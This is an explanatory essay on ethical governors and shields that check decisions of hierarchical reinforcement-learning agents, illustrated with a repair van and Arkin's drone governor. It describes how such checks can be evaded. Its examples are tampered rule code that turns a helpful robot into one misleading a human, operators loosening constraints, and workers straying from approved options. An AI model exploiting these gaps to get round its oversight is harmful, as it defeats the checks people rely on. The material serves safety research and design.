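# Ethical governors in hierarchical agents: what a fairness or safety check on high-level decisions can and cannot enforce

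## Hierarchical agents and the places where a check can be inserted

A hierarchical agent is an artificial decision-maker that divides its work between levels. An upper level, the manager, picks a goal or an extended course of action, and a lower level, the worker, chooses the individual steps to carry it out. Together they form a hierarchical policy. Engineers build robots, game-playing programs and software assistants this way, largely because long tasks are easier to learn and plan in pieces.

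An ethical governor is a separate module that permits, blocks or changes an agent's decisions according to stated rules. The name comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed such a module for armed robots. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a similar module is called a shield. Whoever builds a governor has to write down exactly what it checks (the specification) and decide where in the agent it sits. A manager-level check is a governor with access to the manager's decisions but to nothing below them.

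The example used throughout is a repair company with one robotic van for two districts, north and south. The manager picks the next job and the route to it, and the worker drives the van and does the repair. Under the company's safety rule, the van may not use the road past the school between 8:00 and 15:00. Under its fairness rule, the share of reported faults that the van reaches within 24 hours, measured over a week, may differ between the districts by at most ten percentage points. A limit like this on the difference between groups is called a group fairness requirement.

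### States, actions and options

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the environment is in a state *s* and the agent picks an action *a*. The environment then returns a number, the reward *r*, and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on *s* and *a*. For the van, the state holds its position, the clock, the open jobs and the week's service record. An action is a single move, such as a turn at a junction, and the reward might be one point for each finished repair. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

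An action in an MDP lasts one step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the option, which can last many steps and is now a widely used formal account of what a manager chooses. An option is a triple (I, π, β), where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy that picks actions while it runs, and β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. In the paper's first example, opening a door, the option may start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends once the door is open. "Go to the burst pipe by the ring road and mend it" has the same three parts. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the same mathematics covers single actions and longer tasks.

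A manager that lets each option run to its end decides again only when the last one has finished. One job may take twenty minutes and the next two hours, and the decisions therefore fall at irregular intervals. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a model in which every decision has a random duration as well as a random result. The value of picking option *o* in state *s* is then

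Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) ],

where E stands for the expected value, *k* is the number of steps the option lasts, *s′* is the state in which it ends, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there. With γ = 0.9, whatever follows a ten-step option counts for about 35% of its face value. Everything that happens between *s* and *s′* collapses into one sum of rewards and one jump. A module that reads only the manager's decisions has this same compressed view of the agent's conduct.

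### What a manager hands down

An option from a fixed list is the easiest output to check, since a designer can review the list in advance. Feudal reinforcement learning replaces the list with commands. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) introduced the method with a chain of managers, each of which sets tasks for the level below and rewards their completion. Under a principle called reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its command, whether or not the result serves the level above the manager. A command need not mean anything to the sub-managers at first, because it gets its meaning from training. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a general form in which the manager picks a goal from a goal space, which can be the entire state space or some abstraction of it, and only the top manager receives the reward from the environment.

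How well a governor can check such goals depends on their form. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats a goal as another type of action for the manager. If there are three objects in a room, the manager may have three messages, each of which gives the worker a reward for being close to one of the objects. A governor can filter three messages as easily as three options. The manager in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead outputs a direction in a state space that the network has learned. A governor cannot apply a rule about a school road to such a vector unless somebody first builds a translation from the vector back to streets.

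Managers can also delegate in ordinary language. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews agents in which a phrase identifies the option, and others in which a large language model splits a task into subtasks. One of these systems, JARVIS-1, already checks the manager's output. A language model drafts a short plan, tests it in a simulated "self-check", and only then sends it to a low-level controller. Language-model orchestrators that pass whole jobs to other models also delegate in this way.

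### Four places for a governor

At 7:45 on a Thursday the van stands free at its depot. Two jobs are open. One is a boiler in the north, which a customer reported an hour ago. The other is a burst pipe in the south with a report time of 8:30 the day before, so the van has 45 minutes left to reach it within the limit. So far this week the van has reached 34 of 40 northern faults in time (85%) and 23 of 30 southern ones (76.7%). The manager has three options:

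- the boiler, which would occupy the van until after nine;
- the pipe by the school road, with arrival at 8:00 (in normal traffic the van enters the school road at 7:55 and leaves it at 7:58);
- the pipe by the ring road, with arrival at 8:10.

The manager's training rewarded finished repairs and nothing else. Its policy ranks the school road first, the boiler second and the ring road last.

| Place of the governor | What it receives | What it can change | How often it acts |
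|---|---|---|---|
| Before the manager's choice | The state and the full list of options | The list | Once per manager decision |
| Between the manager's choice and the worker's start | The state and the chosen option | That choice | Once per manager decision |
| Between the worker and the environment | The state and the next single action | That action | At every step |
| In the reward | States and actions, after the fact | The reward, and through it later behaviour | At every violation during training |

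**Restricting the menu.** Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call a governor at the first of these places a preemptive shield. They designed theirs for single actions, but it is easy to extend to options because every state already has a list of options that may start there, and the governor can remove some of them. On the Thursday in question, it removes two of the three options. With the boiler first, the van would miss the deadline for the pipe, the tallies would become 35 of 41 and 23 of 31, and the gap would grow to 11.2 points. On the school road, a three-minute delay could keep the van there past 8:00. The manager therefore takes the ring road, the only option left.

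If roadworks had also closed the ring road, the list would have been empty. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave at least one permitted action. A designer who filters options has to guarantee this too, for instance by adding an option to wait at the depot, but that doesn't help if waiting breaks the fairness rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer variant. It multiplies the probability of each option by an estimate of option safety, which is the probability that the option runs to its end without breaking the specification, and then rescales. A doubtful route is then rarely chosen but remains available.

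**Vetting the choice.** At the second place, the governor receives a single proposal, the pipe by the school road, and refuses it. Alshiekh and colleagues call this arrangement a post-posed shield. In the simplest version, the shield substitutes a safe choice of its own. In another version they propose, the agent supplies a ranking and the shield takes the first safe entry. Here the boiler also fails the check, so the van again sets off for the ring road.

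Vetting produces the same outcome as the shorter menu but places different demands on the manager. Menu restriction needs a manager that can work with a changing list, while vetting also works on a finished policy that nobody can retrain. If the manager is still learning, somebody must decide what reward a refused proposal earns. If it earns the same reward as its replacement, the manager has no reason to stop proposing the school road. Punishing the proposal makes it less attractive, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe choices. In both cases the governor has to stay in place after training.

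**Vetting each worker action.** Now suppose nobody checks the manager, and the van leaves for the school road at 7:45. A lorry delays it, and it reaches the turning at 7:59. A governor that looks only one move ahead permits the turn because the road is still open, but a minute later the van is on a road it must not be on. To prevent this, the governor has to look further ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second and the valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds, so their shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. By the same reasoning, a shield would forbid the van to turn after 7:57, because it needs three minutes to clear the road. Such a shield requires an abstraction, or coarse model, of how the environment can behave, and its guarantee holds only while the real environment behaves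 as the model allows.

This governor can respond to the lorry, which nobody knew about at 7:45. It is poorly placed to enforce the fairness rule, because a left turn looks the same whichever district it delays. If the manager had sent the van to the boiler, each action on the way would have been unobjectionable.

**Adding a penalty to the reward.** The fourth place is the reward, from which the designer subtracts an amount whenever the agent breaks a rule during training. The van takes the school road that Thursday, runs late and incurs the penalty. Over many such mornings, the manager's policy shifts towards the ring road, provided that the penalty outweighs the time saved. Strictly speaking, this is an alternative to a governor, since it does not block or change a decision in progress.

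Ascari and colleagues compared their shield with penalties in a setting close to this example. A simulated agent crosses a grid of streets to reach a goal, and during school time pedestrians stand on the shortest route. On the larger of two maps, where the safe route is a long detour, they tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1.0 against a reward of 1 for arriving. With all six, the agent's average return at the end of training was zero. They also tried a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. With slow adjustment, the agent learned the task but committed more than 800 violations while learning. With the fastest adjustment, violations fell to between 206 and 350, but in three of four settings the agent earned nothing. The outcome can therefore depend heavily on a number that the designer has to guess, although these were tuning runs with three to five repetitions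 each, and on the smaller map the agent could reach the goal with every penalty.

In feudal agents with strict reward hiding, only the top manager receives the reward from the environment, including any penalty it contains. The worker that drives the van gets its reward for reaching the address, whichever road it takes.

### The case for the manager's level, and its price

The first reason to check high-level decisions is that there are few of them. Klissarov and colleagues note that hundreds of single steps may reduce to a handful of choices between options. The van's manager might decide eight times a day while the worker acts thousands of times. A check that requires a long simulation or a human dispatcher's signature is practical eight times a day.

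The manager's choices are also easier to interpret. Klissarov and colleagues contrast the forces at a robot's joints, from which an observer can learn very little, with a sequence of skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". They suggest that hierarchy could give people an interface for following an agent's reasoning and correcting it. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. The learned directions of feudal networks, for example, are hard to interpret. Where the manager's options do have plain meanings, rules can use the same terms, such as "district" and "route", which are absent from low-level actions like turning the wheel.

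Options also make it easier to look ahead. Sutton and colleagues showed this on a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, with the goal in one of the doorways. Their planning method worked backwards from the goal in repeated passes. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per pass, so most of the grid still had none after two passes. Two passes were enough to give every cell an accurate value when the method used options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. A governor that has to estimate where a choice will lead benefits in the same way, because a model of the whole option replaces a long chain of one-step predictions, each with its own error.

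A manager-level check depends on each option doing what its name suggests. The governor approves "the pipe by the ring road", but the worker's policy determines where the van actually goes. If the worker has learned a shortcut past the school, the check cannot detect or stop the van taking it. The governor's control is also coarse. It can refuse the trip by the school road, but it cannot hold the van at the junction for two minutes unless the manager has an option for that. Similarly, in the grid of rooms, the doorway options alone could never fully solve a task whose goal was in the middle of a room.

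The other loss comes from commitment. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward an agent loses when its manager must wait for each subtask to finish. In a small grid world they built to show the effect, the agent loses one point per step. A manager that trains and operates under full commitment scores −12 on average. The same manager scores −11 if it can choose again at every step, and −8 if it is also trained to do so. These figures measure reward in one constructed case, but a governor that acts only between options is subject to the same delay. When the lorry pulls out at 7:50, the governor cannot act until the repair ends.

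The obvious remedy is to interrupt the option. Sutton and colleagues let an agent compare, at each step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switch when the second is higher. A governor could likewise repeat its check while the option runs, but it would then act as often as a check on the worker and save fewer decisions. It would also need a rule for when stopping is acceptable. Liu and Jing show that in hierarchies of more than two levels, choosing again from above can make the result worse, because the subtasks may serve different rewards from the task above them. The van has only two levels, but a governor that called it away halfway through mending the pipe would leave the southern customer with the water off and the floor torn up.

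## The ethical governor: its original design and the objections to it

Arkin took the word "governor" from the steam engine. In James Watt's device, two weights spin with the engine, swing outwards as it speeds up and close the steam valve, which keeps the engine near a set speed. In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, demonstrated a software governor for armed drones, with US Army funding. It was meant to keep lethal force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces in a particular operation may fire. The drone's behavioural controller, the software that turns sensor readings into an immediate response, proposes an attack. The governor then passes it on, alters it or cancels it.

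Arkin intended the governor to be one of several safeguards. The notes in FoAM's *robot ethics* quote the abstract of an earlier report in which he recommended four mechanisms. The first suppresses an unethical response after the controller has produced it. The others build ethical limits into the behaviours themselves, use an emotion-like component to adapt the robot's conduct after a violation, and advise operators of their responsibility for using the machine.

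### From evidence to permission

Each time the controller proposes a response, the governor first derives logical assertions from sensor data, the mission orders, outside intelligence and the proposed response itself. Typical assertions are "target is discriminated", meaning the drone has identified the target with enough certainty, and "target is in proximity of a cultural landmark".

It then tests the assertions against its constraints. A constraint is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a description for human readers, an on/off flag and a formula. The formula for protecting cultural property is

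TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

If both assertions hold, the formula is true and the attack is forbidden. An attack goes ahead only if it passes five tests:

1. The drone has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need, and somebody has accepted responsibility.
2. The drone's certainty about the target exceeds a threshold that somebody set before the mission.
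3. Every active prohibition comes out false.
4. At least one active obligation comes out true, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. A search finds a way to attack that causes no more incidental damage than the target justifies.

When a proposal fails the governor's check, a gate in front of the weapons replaces it with a non-lethal response. In the prototype, the drone continues its mission. The governor also reports which constraint blocked the proposal, so that the planner or a human commander can look for an alternative.

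The fourth test blocks any attack that no rule requires, even if no rule forbids it. This suits lethal force, where the safe default is to do nothing. The same test would keep the repair van in its depot until a rule required it to leave. A governor for ordinary work has to permit whatever its rules do not forbid, as the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do. Arkin, however, told Weng in an interview for the website Robohub that the architecture should generalise beyond military robots, and that his group had already developed an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care.

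The governor stores its constraints in two memories. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which seldom change. Changing them there requires "two-key permission", so no one can do it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.

### Choosing the least harmful attack

The fifth test checks proportionality, the principle that incidental harm must not be excessive in relation to the military gain. In this test the governor can change how the attack is carried out, as well as permit or refuse it. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards the positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated "carnage", a count of casualties and damage to buildings. If that position would still do too much harm, the governor repeats the search with a less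 effective weapon, and it cancels the attack if no weapon is left.

A table sets how much collateral damage is too much, based on the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. It permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Limiting this damage can conflict with choosing an effective weapon. In the team's hypothetical weapon data, the chain gun has an effectiveness of 2% against a small convoy and endangers non-combatants within one foot of the impact, while a guided bomb has an effectiveness of 90% and endangers them within 2,000 feet.

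Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. They set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In the first of the two scenarios they describe, the drone finds enemy troops at a funeral, inside a zone where the mission orders allow attacks. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor cancels the attack.

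The second target is a convoy, with a hospital to the west, a full apartment block to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition protects the convoy and an obligation to engage it applies, so the search begins. It rejects positions from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment block, and selects one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits this risk because the team has given targets in the area a necessity level of 2. At level 1, the table would forbid the same attack.

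These runs show that the logic gives the intended answer when the assertions are true, but they don't test how often the assertions would be true. In both scenarios the drone identifies its target correctly, and Arkin's team call accurate identification "despite the fog of war" a major assumption. If a drone mistook a wedding party's cars for a military convoy, it could still attack the guests even if every later test worked perfectly. The controller also didn't learn anything, so the runs provide no evidence about how a governor would perform if the controller were trained against it.

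### From the weapons to the manager

In a hierarchy of managers and workers, Arkin's governor sits near the bottom, between the software that picks actions and the hardware that performs them. It still has some of the advantages of a manager-level check, because it examines only lethal responses, which are rare, and its rules can use words like "hospital" and "convoy".

If such a governor is moved up to the manager, it has to rely on forecasts instead of present facts. Before a drone fires, the governor can check whether the target is near a hospital. When the van's manager picks a route at 7:45, the governor has to predict whether the van will be on the school road after 8:00. Because its formulas can only be true or false, it also needs a rule for how probable a forecast must be to count as true.

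Cancelling is also more likely to break a rule, because waiting at the depot can violate the van's fairness rule, whereas holding fire rarely violates any. A worker can also depart from an approved route, but no shot can bypass the gate in front of the weapons.

But a refusal at the manager's level disrupts less. When Arkin's governor blocks an action, the refusal goes back up to a planner, which must start again, perhaps with the drone already over the target. The van's manager receives the refusal before the van has moved and can still choose another job.

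### A governor that generates its own alternatives

A governor can also propose actions. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) tests one that does, called an Ethical Layer. Its three modules run in a loop. The first generates several possible actions for the robot, the second predicts the outcome of each, and the third scores the predicted outcomes against ethical rules. The layer can then block a behaviour or enforce one.

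Two Nao robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall, were placed in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two buttons on the floor. A red robot stood in for a human who has to reach the correct button without knowing which one it is. A blue robot had this information and ran the Ethical Layer. About once a second, the layer evaluated five alternatives: go to the left or right button, point to the left or right button, or do nothing. These resemble a manager's options more than single actions, since walking to a button takes many steps.

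The prediction module ran a simple simulation that extended both robots' paths from their current speeds. In the simulation, the "human" headed for the button closest to its direction of movement. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, both simulated robots stopped there. If the simulated blue robot pointed to a button, the "human" changed course and went to that button.

The evaluation module then gave each predicted outcome a score for each of the two robots,

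q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where *d* is the distance between that robot's final position and the wrong button. With distances in metres, a robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The layer enforced the alternative with the highest total, provided that the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2.

For a helpful robot, the total is the human's score alone. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that sets this total, using first the robot's own score and then the negative of the human's score.

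| Score that the layer maximises | Human heads for the wrong button | Human heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|
| The human's | Robot points to the right button | Robot does nothing |
| The robot's own | Robot goes to the right button itself | Robot goes to the right button itself |
| The negative of the human's | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the wrong button |

The last robot never goes to the right button itself and gains nothing from its behaviour. Like the helpful robot, it predicts that the human will follow its advice. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building an ethical robot also means building most of an unethical one, because helping people effectively takes the same knowledge of them as harming them.

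In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), written with Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, Winfield described the few lines of code that hold the ethical rules as a single point of vulnerability. Any robot can be hacked, he argued, but a very small change to these lines does unusual damage.

How far this applies to other governors depends on what they can do. If someone deletes the cemetery rule from Arkin's governor, it permits attacks that the rule would have blocked, but only ones that the controller proposes. A change to the proportionality search could do more harm, because reversing the comparison that keeps the least harmful position would make the search keep the most harmful one. Similarly, a governor that can only refuse the van's jobs leaves the company, at worst, with the choices its manager would have made anyway. But a governor that ranks jobs by their effect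 on the gap between north and south could keep the south waiting all week if someone reversed the sign. That is a reason to let the governor refuse jobs but leave the manager to choose them.

The experiment was small and demonstrates only deliberate tampering by someone with access to the code. Vanderelst and Winfield show three repetitions of each case, and their "human" was a robot programmed to take advice, whereas a real person might stop trusting a robot after losing twice. Neither robot was trained, and the experiment included no search for weaknesses in the rules, so it does not show whether an agent would learn to get round rules that nobody has altered.

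### Whose side is the governor on?

Matthias, a philosopher who had spent over a decade as a software developer, raised a more basic objection. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he called the comparison with the steam engine dangerously misleading. He explained much of his reasoning more plainly in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*.

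The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself. Matthias's first premise is that a military has no comparable interest in a working moral governor. Impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so a military that writes its own rules will interpret them in its own favour. The code is secret, so neither the public nor the enemy can check it. He concludes that the governor, as Arkin proposed it, cannot control a robot effectively.

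Arkin told Communications of the ACM that armed forces want to win wars, but also worry about war-crimes charges, their soldiers' morale and hostility among local people. They train their troops to obey the laws of war for these reasons, and he argues that their robots must obey them too. This answers the claim that a military has no interest in a working governor. It is less reassuring about violations that nobody would discover, since those wouldn't lead to charges or public anger.

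The two-key rule offers some protection against a single officer who wants to loosen the laws of war, but less if both key-holders want to loosen them. It also covers only long-term memory, so an operator who wants to attack more freely could leave the laws untouched and raise a target's necessity level from 2 to 5, where the table permits high collateral damage. Arkin's team also gave each constraint its on/off flag partly to allow operator overrides.

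Vanderelst and Winfield consider a stronger safeguard, in which the robot would have to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and would shut down if this failed. They think such a system is feasible but doubt that it would stop a determined designer or hacker. Even when authentication works, it proves only that the rules match the copy on the server. An organisation that runs the server could still give the robot weak rules.

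They conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that legislation has to. At the time, they knew of no binding code of conduct for robotics, although weapons and product liability laws already covered parts of it. Winfield later called for tougher testing of ethical machines before certification and more regulatory oversight of those in use. Matthias similarly wanted independent third parties to design the moral modules, with code open to the public. He also suggested an international ban on autonomous war robots, modeled on agreements against landmines, with the United Nations monitoring compliance.

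The first premise is therefore a sound warning about who writes and guards the rules, but "impossible" goes too far. Hauliers who might prefer to do without speed limiters still use them because the law requires it and inspectors check. A comparable inspector is hard to imagine for secret military code but easier to imagine for the repair company, whose conflict of interest also varies from rule to rule. The company wants its van to stay off the school road if driving there brings a fine, but it has much less to lose if the van serves the south a little worse each week and nobody publishes the figures.

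### Morality as correction

A steam governor works by negative feedback, comparing the engine's speed with a reference and acting to reduce the difference. Matthias argues, as a second premise, that moral behaviour is not a matter of correcting deviations from a "reference ethical action", contrary to what the governor metaphor suggests.

This description of the 2009 prototype is only partly accurate. The governor's prohibitions rule out a set of responses and leave the controller free to propose anything else, rather than steering the drone toward an ideal action. Only the proportionality search computes something like a best action.

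Matthias also argues that the metaphor overlooks conscience and dissent, an objection that is harder to answer. He reminds Reisener and Lehr of people who saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and of those who refused to shoot at fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. A governor can also refuse an order, but only on grounds already written into its constraints. It cannot judge that the constraints themselves are wrong, so a regime that wanted to fire on demonstrators would leave out the rule against it.

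Reisener and Lehr put it to Matthias that human soldiers also act unethically, partly because of the stress of war. Matthias agreed, but denied that this justifies replacing them with machines. Some customers steal, he said, but nobody proposes to let only machines do the shopping. Neither this analogy nor the two simulated attacks can show how often soldiers would violate the laws of war compared with robots under a governor. Matthias's objection is strongest where the people who write the rules cannot be trusted, and weak against a company that uses a governor to keep its van off one road and doesn't claim that the van has a conscience.

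### Laws, orders and morals

The third premise is that Arkin's concept confuses laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the interview, Matthias takes his example from rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies within enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering any plane under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority, which would make an airliner both protected and a legitimate target.

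The prototype would resolve this particular conflict. It checks prohibitions first, and one true prohibition is enough to cancel an attack, so the airliner would be safe if the drone recognised it as civilian. But Arkin's team chose that order when they designed the governor, and the rules of engagement do not specify it.

The two stores partly answer the charge of confusion, since they keep the laws of war apart from the orders for one mission and make the laws harder to change. During a test, however, the governor treats both as formulas that are true or false, and the formulas do not show whether they come from a treaty that binds both sides or from an order that a few officers wrote last week. Matthias's main objection is that these officers write the rules of engagement in secret and answer to nobody outside, so experimental "moral" controllers would settle ethical questions of the battlefield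 without public scrutiny or democratic control.

The van's two rules differ in a similar way. The company chose the limit of ten percentage points and may raise it to fifteen, but the ban on the school road could be a traffic regulation, which the company may not waive. A governor needs to record each rule's origin so that the next engineer to edit the file knows which rules the company can change. Arkin's constraints have a field for this, but the prototype uses it only to inform people.

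### Two proposals from 2026

Recent designs replace true-or-false formulas with numbers. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control in Autonomous* Robotic Manipulation, propose a governor for a robot arm that reads a written description of the task before the arm starts. In effect this is a manager-level check, since it judges the whole task once and never sees a single movement. A small language model, trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score,

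R = 0.6 × (probability of "unsafe") + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance).

Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two class probabilities, and variance measures how far apart the two probabilities are. With two classes, variance is greatest when uncertainty is smallest, so these last two terms of the score counteract each other, and the score mostly follows the estimated probability. If the score stays below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe pose.

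The model classified 73% of 2,782 test descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe tasks, about one in three, and flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones, about one in five. During training, its error fell almost to zero on the training examples but roughly tripled on unseen ones, a sign that it was memorising. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge this overfitting but still describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with the classifier missing a third of the unsafe tasks. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also reject more acceptable tasks. The robot arm was tested only in simulation.

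Arkin's governor required somebody to state what was forbidden. A learned check's rule is instead implicit in thousands of labelled examples, so nobody can read it or correct it line by line. The text of a decision may also leave out the most important information. For example, "Hand over the knife" doesn't specify whether the recipient is a cook or a toddler.

The other proposal moves back down to the actuators. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, describe a filter that corrects an action as little as possible. They place it in a line of earlier designs that includes GRACE, which separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of the task, and methods for formally verifying a governor's ethical choices. Given the policy's proposed action u₀, the filter picks the action *u* that minimises

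(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u),

where Ψ is a weighted sum of the norm violations and η sets how much they count. This comes closer than Arkin's prototype to the model of morality that Matthias criticised, since the filter measures a deviation and acts against it.

The correction may not remove the violation. Suppose the van's policy proposes 40 km/h where the limit is 30, and Ψ is the excess speed. With η = 10, the filter picks 35 km/h, which is still over the limit. It picks 30 km/h only if η is at least 20. A prohibition in Arkin's sense has no parameter like η that determines whether it is enforced.

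Batzorig and colleagues also keep a running total of violations, which they call mechanical guilt. The total addresses a gap in governors that judge one action at a time, which can miss small deviations that add up to an unacceptable result. The formula for the total allows later violations to count for less than earlier ones. An auditor of the van's weekly record would have to turn that discount off so that Friday's missed deadline counts as much as Monday's.

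Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated agents that cross a shared space to reach separate goals. Without it, the agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Norms that applied to each agent alone reduced this only to 17.9%. Norms on the distance between pairs of agents reduced it to 3.1%, and a further norm against deadlock reduced it to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. All the versions had the same task and differed only in their norms, so the gain came from including norms about pairs of agents. The experiment does not isolate any benefit from evaluating whole trajectories. Batzorig and colleagues assume that somebody can specify the norms in advance, and they leave a comparison with shields and earlier ethical governors to future work.

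## Judging a whole course of action before it starts

A governor that vets the manager's choice has to predict what the worker will do with it. Alshiekh and colleagues solved a smaller version of this problem, for single actions. Their shield either limits which actions the agent can choose or corrects the agent's choice, and both versions depend on a calculation completed before the agent starts.

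The calculation treats safety as a game between two players. The first picks the agent's actions, and the second picks what the environment does next, within the limits of the abstraction. The second player wins if the specification is ever violated. The algorithm works backwards from the violations to find all the states from which the first player can always prevent one. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states. For the water tank, the game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

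Besides the safety guarantee, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if a later violation has a non-zero probability in some environment consistent with the abstraction. In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, the car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.

A non-zero probability is a strict standard, though. If the abstraction allows a lorry to hold up the van for ten minutes on the school road, the shield has to keep the van from entering after 7:47, even if such a delay happens only once a year. The problem is worse for options than for single actions, because much more can go wrong in a twenty-minute job than in a single turn, and somebody has to model all of it.

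### The safety of an option

Ascari and colleagues use probabilities instead of certainties, starting from probabilistic logic shielding, an existing method for single actions. In this method, a short program lists what the sensors report, with a probability for each item, and rules such as "a move is unsafe if it leads into a cell with a pedestrian". If the sensors give a probability of 0.2 that a pedestrian is in the cell to the left, moving left has a safety of 0.8. The program doesn't need a model of how the environment will develop, but it evaluates only the next step.

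Their extension, Probabilistic Option Shielding, gives a score to the whole option. The option safety of *o* in state *s* is

P(safe | s, o) = E[ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ ],

where pᵢ is the safety of the *i*-th action and *k* is the number of steps until the option ends. The expected value averages over everything that can vary from run to run: the worker's actions, the environment's responses and the moment at which the option stops.

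If an option lasts ten steps and each step has a safety of 0.99, the option's safety is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. With a hundred such steps, it falls to about 0.37. A limit of 1% risk per step can therefore permit a large risk over the whole option, which a check on one action at a time would not detect.

The average matters when the danger depends on chance. Suppose the van leaves for the school road at 7:45, and on one morning in ten a lorry keeps it there past 8:00, when the road closes. On the other nine mornings, every step has a safety of 1, so the product is 1. On the tenth, a step on the closed road has a safety of 0, so the product is 0. The option safety is the average over the ten mornings, 0.9. A check of the first step alone would return 1, because leaving the depot breaks no rule.

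Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities gives the right probability for the whole course of action only if failures at different steps are independent once the path is known. Ascari and colleagues state this as an assumption. A camera that is broken all day on 1% of days would violate it. If the camera is the only source of risk, a ten-step trip is safe with probability 0.99, but the product is 0.904, so the error here is on the cautious side.

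The score also covers only what happens before the option ends, so it does not estimate whether the van can continue safely from the southern customer's door.

### Learning the score from experience

To calculate an option's safety directly, a governor would have to know every way the trip could unfold. Ascari and colleagues avoid this by writing the score in terms of itself. After the first action, with safety *p*, the option either ends in the new state *s′* or continues from there. Hence

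P(safe | s, o) = E[ p × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o) ) ],

where β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in *s′*. If it ends, the bracket equals 1 and no further risk counts. If it continues, *p* is multiplied by the safety of the rest. In the ten-step example, the last step scores 0.99, the last two score 0.980, and the calculation works back to 0.904 at the start.

Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if the option always ends within some number *N* of steps. This needs proof because an equation that refers to itself may have no solution or many. To find the solution, they start with any guess between 0 and 1 for each state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. After at most *N* rounds, the guesses equal the true scores. The proof compares two starting guesses and shows that, after *n* rounds, the gap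 between them is at most the original gap times the probability that the option is still running after *n* steps. That probability is zero at *N* steps.

Without a limit on duration, the equation may not determine a score. If an option sends the van round a roundabout for ever, with every step perfectly safe, the equation reduces to "the score equals the score", which any number satisfies. Either a maximum duration for each option or a time limit on the whole episode prevents this.

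The rounds in the theorem still use the probabilities of the next state, which the governor doesn't have. It therefore learns from observed steps. Ascari and colleagues keep an estimate P̂ for each state and option, called a safety critic, and update it after every step by temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn predictions from later predictions. The target for the update is

y = p × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P̂(safe | s′, o) ),

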